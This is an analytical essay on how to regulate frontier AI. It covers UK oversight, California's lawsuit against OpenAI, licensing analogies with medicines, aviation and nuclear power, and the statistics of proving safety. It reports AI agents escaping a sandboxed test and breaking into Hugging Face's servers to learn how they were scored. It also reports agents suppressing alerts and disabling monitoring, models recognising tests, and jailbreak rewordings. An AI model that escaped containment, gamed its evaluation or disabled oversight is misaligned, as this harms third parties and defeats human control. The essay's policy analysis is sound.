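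The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government, but it is not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, or that any action will follow if the institute and the company disagree about safety. The institute could publish its worrying test results for GPT-6 Astra, but it could not restrict the model.

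The committee thought the decision about which risks to accept must rest with the government, answerable to Parliament. It recommended targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It admitted that none of these would be enough alone. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction, and some of these companies, especially in China, release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. No regulator can recall every copy, so the committee wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

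Other parliamentarians had already pressed the government. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the joint committee on human rights wanted an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government was struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should cover.

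On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) lists his four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must check their work, and AI should serve the good of humanity. Burnham read out a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

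These principles give no British official the power to intervene. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. There is a case for that order because few frontier developers are British, but Britain could also make access to its market conditional on safety, as it does with medicines.

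### From break-in to lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way out. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the evaluator METR (2026) later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board.

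About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into its servers. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers to the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

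California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, although nobody was injured and the damage was far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. He alleges that the company developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

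Bonta relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. California's courts require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and they can weigh the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. OpenAI will therefore be able to cite the benefits of its research in its defence, which HSE would not accept for an intolerable risk.

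Bonta uses the break-in to support both claims. For the nuisance claim, it is an example of the danger occurring, and *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls it "entirely foreseeable". For the fraud claim, he contrasts it with OpenAI's assurances about safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public about only 27.

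Bonta also cites OpenAI's publications. In October the company disclosed that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and in November it reported that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such disclosures in court might discourage other companies from making them. But Bonta is also suing over incidents that OpenAI did not disclose, so withholding information is risky too, as Cruise found with its incomplete video.

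OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other labs have the same problem, that could help OpenAI show that it took as much care as they did, but it wouldn't make its conduct lawful. The limited damage may be a better defence to the nuisance claim. Much of that claim rests on what such agents could do to critical infrastructure in future, and a judge will have to decide how far one break-in proves that danger.

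Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices he calls unlawful and remove the nuisance. He also wants it to give up any profits from those practices and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. The maximum penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing, the maximum would be $400,000. If the court counted one violation for every person OpenAI had misled, the maximum for a million people would be $2.5 billion for each entity.

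The court orders matter more than the money because they could dictate how OpenAI tests its models, but they will take time. California's motor vehicle regulator could suspend Cruise's permits at once, while OpenAI can keep working unless Bonta persuades a judge to stop it.

### A suit to halt frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits had asked the same San Francisco court for much more. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen, which announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026).

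Nonprofits suing four AI companies also invoke the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post, reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful. These include recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November.

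Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of the companies' own statements. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes the companies' leaders warning that the technology could threaten humanity. These warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw a danger, but weaker evidence that any particular model is likely to cause it. The plaintiffs also cite cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out.

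The nonprofits face two obstacles that Bonta does not. First, since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if the practice cost them money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice, so the nonprofits can meet it if they show that they did this. The groups that challenged the 2024 asbestos ban lost on a similar question of standing. Second, California judges can decline such a case if it would draw them into complex economic policy, and the nonprofits are asking a single judge to halt an industry that no legislature has voted to stop.

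Federal law does little to help the plaintiffs. Swenson reports that President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, although he is open to more guardrails. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November want regulation.

### Should officials be able to block training?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines a federal law that would let the government block risky training by frontier AI developers. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and place evaluators inside the companies. Amodei separately suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

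A power over training would cover models that nobody has released, including ones like those that attacked Hugging Face, but it would be harder to use fairly than a power over sales. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so officials would have to judge it from its predecessors, the planned amount of computing power and the company's precautions. They could judge better if they stopped a run partway through, when there is a partly trained model to test.

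David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules too expensive for small rivals to follow, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could gain in this way if the law covered small developers, or if its own staff had a large say in which training counts as risky. But Amodei's proposals cover only frontier developers, and a compulsory wait sets back the leading company most. The power could still be useful whatever his motive. Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause because rivals would carry on, and a law that bound all of them would remove that reason, at least within the United States.

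In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will limit how fast this happens. They want institutions to reform, and they call resilience, or society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. An order against one developer leaves other models available to attackers, whereas a hospital that repairs a flaw in its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

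Resilience helps less against irreversible harms, such as a large number of deaths from an engineered virus. Hospitals with old software can also take years to replace it. Delaying a dangerous model's release can give them time to do so, as Anthropic intended with its restricted release of Mythos.

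## Which lessons from older technologies apply to AI?

Most proposals for deciding when to block an AI model borrow a test or procedure from an older technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that a nuclear weapon is a single kind of device, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies.

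Hatz answers that a comparison can teach something even where it fails. In 1946 the Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve America's lead and refused. Rivals would probably reject an AI treaty for the same reason. This comparison is useful to diplomats, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular model is too dangerous. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants are closer precedents for that decision, because a regulator has to approve each of them.

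### A licence like a medicine's

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) compares foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies build products on, with the riskiest class of medical devices that the FDA regulates. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and concluded that the models are at least as complex as those devices, more novel and potentially just as dangerous. It wanted developers to prove a model's safety before selling it and outside auditors to check the evidence.

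*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the American research group AI Now Institute, covers similar ground but is more doubtful about testing the model itself. FDA reviewers know what a drug is for, so they can check whether it works and what harm it does. The institute thought this approach would best suit finished AI applications. Nobody can list all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance, so the institute suggested looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

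The Ada Lovelace Institute recognised this problem. The FDA can approve even multipurpose medical software because experts agree on how it could hurt someone, and the danger begins when customers receive it. A foundation model may acquire a dangerous ability during training, or only when another company connects it to new tools. The institute still wanted the model itself checked, because a flaw could spread to thousands of products before anyone reviews them. Checking the model seems right for abilities that a developer can test directly, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability. For poor medical advice or unfair hiring, a regulator learns more by examining the finished product.

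Regulators need to check a technology's risks early. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA has the most power before a product goes on sale and much less afterwards, which fits the slow withdrawal of the drug Makena. Drug makers also had to find out how their products worked before they could sell them. AI companies face no such requirement, so a regulator who wants to weigh a model's benefits against its risks has little evidence of the benefits.

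The FDA clears some medical devices because they resemble one already on the market, and over several generations the new devices can drift far from the original. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this "predicate creep". If an AI company compares each new model only with the previous one, its models can drift in the same way.

Opponents of AI licensing point to patients who die while waiting for a drug to be approved. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers. The FDA first approved one in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. That is a serious harm, but whether AI licensing would do comparable harm depends on how long it delays new models and what people can use in the meantime. Using last year's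 model for a few more months is very different from waiting ten years for a treatment with no good substitute.

### What older industries write down

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* compares five AI companies' safety frameworks with practice in other fields. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster. The paper notes that NASA often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the figure at which it would stop. Oil companies distinguish documented risks, which a manager has accepted or planned for, from risks they did not expect. They investigate near misses partly so that unexpected risks become documented ones.

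The AI frameworks instead listed foreseeable dangers and tests for them. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or how likely its tests were to miss a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues read versions from 2023 to 2025, but their criticism still applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. They want companies to publish these numbers, even if they are guesses, so that outsiders can challenge them.

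In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority, rather than the company, set the acceptable chance of failure and the conditions of use. Engineers would then test whether the system met that limit. American aviation has a similar limit, under which a failure that would prevent safe flight should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues noted that American nuclear regulators also use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

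According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), both industries start with specific accidents that a design must withstand, then use probabilities to look for combinations that this list misses. AI regulators could copy the first step now by requiring safeguards to withstand a fixed set of attacks, even without knowing how likely each attack is.

### Fifteen thousand years without an accident

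Suppose a regulator wanted an AI system to meet HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, which is 1 in 5,000 a year. The most direct evidence would be a long period without such an accident. If accidents happen at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rate × T). For 95% confidence, that chance must be only 5% when the true rate is exactly at the limit:

e^(−T/5,000) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 system-years

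The requirement is 15,000 system-years without an accident, where a system-year is one system running for one year. A single accident during that period would raise the requirement to about 23,700. The 15,000 figure comes from the same arithmetic that drug researchers use, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the "rule of 3". If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, its true risk could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%.

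The calculation assumes that the accident rate is constant, the system and its use do not change, systems fail independently, and someone notices every accident. If a developer replaces a model after six months without an accident, a regulator has only half a system-year of data and can be 95% confident only that the rate was below six accidents a year. OpenAI had planned to launch a successor to GPT-6 Astra within two months.

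Running many copies of a system does not shorten the time needed to show that the whole fleet meets the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. 60,000 copies would reach 15,000 system-years in three months, but if each copy only just met the limit, together they would cause 12 disasters a year. To keep the whole fleet within the limit, each copy's rate would have to be below 1 in 300 million a year. Showing that would take 900 million copy-years, which 60,000 copies would need 15,000 years to accumulate.

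When a developer replaces an AI model, the old model's record might count towards the new one, but only if the two are similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that even a repair can make a program worse by an unknown amount, so engineers must run it for a long time afterwards to regain confidence. Replacing an AI model is usually a much bigger change than a repair. Longer testing brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults appear first. In one program, about twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

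### How other industries manage without a record

Aviation has come closest to solving this problem for software. Nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours by testing, so regulators approved software largely on the basis of how its makers wrote and checked it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought this inadequate, because good practice does not guarantee such reliability. Levy and Perl point out that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the main standard. That record is impressive, but it excludes the 737 MAX crashes, because the software did what Boeing had designed it to do, even though the design was dangerous.

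Nuclear engineers calculated risks from the failure rates of a plant's parts. They also wrote safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). AI developers can write safety cases too, but a model has no separate parts with known failure rates that they could include.

Makers of driverless cars have a similar problem, because they would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer deaths per mile than American drivers do. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates that 69 million could be enough if engineers already had good evidence of the car's safety. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) describe in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* how a company can start with limited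 operation and expand as its record of safe operation grows.

A gradual release would also suit AI models. It would reveal common failures while few people are exposed, but it can't rule out a rare disaster. Simulated tests can add experience quickly, but their results depend on how realistic the simulation is, and models such as Astra often seem to recognise when they are in one. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that if nobody can demonstrate the required safety, a government may set a lower standard at first, but should openly present this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

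### Many uses and no single benefit

Risk management normally begins with what a product is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that this is difficult for a frontier model because its abilities depend on the user's instructions and the tools connected to it. The closest older case is an industrial chemical, the solvent methylene chloride, which the EPA judged use by use. A court rejected the EPA's rule for lack of evidence, but the approach still makes sense for AI. The EU's list of banned AI practices works in a similar way.

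Rules that allow some uses of a technology and ban others are weaker when a harmful use looks like a good one. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in a program. The seller of a solvent can see who is buying it by the drum, but an AI company often sees only an account and a question.

The people who benefit from AI may also differ from those who bear its risks. The AI Now Institute notes that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people who have less power than they do and may not know it is being used. A patient can weigh a drug's side effects against the relief it brings, but a rejected job applicant is more like a chemical plant's neighbour, who bears a risk mainly for the benefit of others.

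### People who want to cause harm

Pumps fail by accident, but an attacker looks for the moment when a failure would do the most harm. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. If a model wrongly obeys one wording in 20, someone who tries 50 unrelated wordings has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Levy and Perl's own method covers accidental errors but not deliberate attacks.

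Aviation and nuclear security are the closest precedents, and they rely less on calculated probabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that the FAA tries to prevent misuse by controlling access, screening staff and guarding against unauthorised activity. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly limited their best hacking tools to selected users. Such limits are easier to enforce at an airport, where guards can check a person's identity, than online, where an attacker can use a stolen account.

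Lessons from older industries are less useful when an AI itself carries out an intrusion, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A capable model might interfere with its own safety assessment, which Collman and colleagues stress a reactor can't do. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a machine such as a reactor.

### The same fault everywhere

Aircraft of the same design share its faults, so the FAA sends the same order to every operator. It could ground all the American 737 MAXs because airlines had other aircraft. But if thousands of hospitals and banks built their services on one AI model, withdrawing it could itself cause harm.

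Raman and colleagues describe how the FDA estimates the danger of a faulty medical device from the chance of a malfunction, the chance that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients. For an AI product with 100 million users, a yearly malfunction rate of one in a million and a one-in-ten chance of harm would mean an average of about ten injuries a year. But if a single update triggers the fault in every copy, many people could be hurt on the same day after years with no injuries.

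The nuclear industry uses backups that differ in design from the main system. A hospital could do the same by keeping a second company's model, though two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Staff who can still do the job without AI are a more dependable backup. An AI developer can fix all the copies it hosts at once, while Boeing has to wait for mechanics to modify each aircraft.

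### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, which is easier than recalling almost any older product. But once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. The closest comparison is asbestos left in buildings after a ban, which regulators can only control. Unlike asbestos, weights can be copied endlessly at almost no cost.

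Anyone deciding whether to publish a model must therefore allow for mistakes that nobody can reverse. Raman and colleagues suggest setting the limit for published models well below the ability of a human expert, perhaps halfway, because users can also remove the safeguards. They admit their thresholds will be imperfect, and it is unclear how anyone would measure half an expert's ability to make a weapon. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted hosting sites and cloud companies to take dangerous models down. That would slow a model's spread but could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

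### Where existing rules are enough

Many of these difficulties disappear when a company uses AI for one defined job. Regulators of cars, medicines and banks already know what harm to look for in their fields, so they arguably need no separate theory of intolerable AI risk. The AI Now Institute's finding that applications are easier to assess than base models supports this view. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted existing agencies to approve particular uses, but it wanted the model checked as well.

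The argument works well for driverless cars. California's DMV could restrict Waymo because its cars kept entering closed roadworks, without having to understand the software. The argument also works for a system that reads X-rays, since doctors can compare its answers with patients' later diagnoses. Even there, frequent updates are a problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes checks before release as a "moving target" because AI changes quickly. A regulator can reduce the problem by approving one version and requiring new evidence for any important change.

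Where the evidence is still too uncertain, Raman and colleagues would let regulators keep AI out of specific high-stakes uses, such as healthcare or lending, before the risk becomes critical. This is a narrower measure than banning a model that might be adequate for other work.

Sector rules are much weaker against dangers that arise outside any approved use. A criminal who wants help with a virus won't seek approval from a medicines agency. A general chatbot can give medical advice although nobody sold it as a medical device. A sector regulator also would have had no finished product to approve before the attack on Hugging Face.
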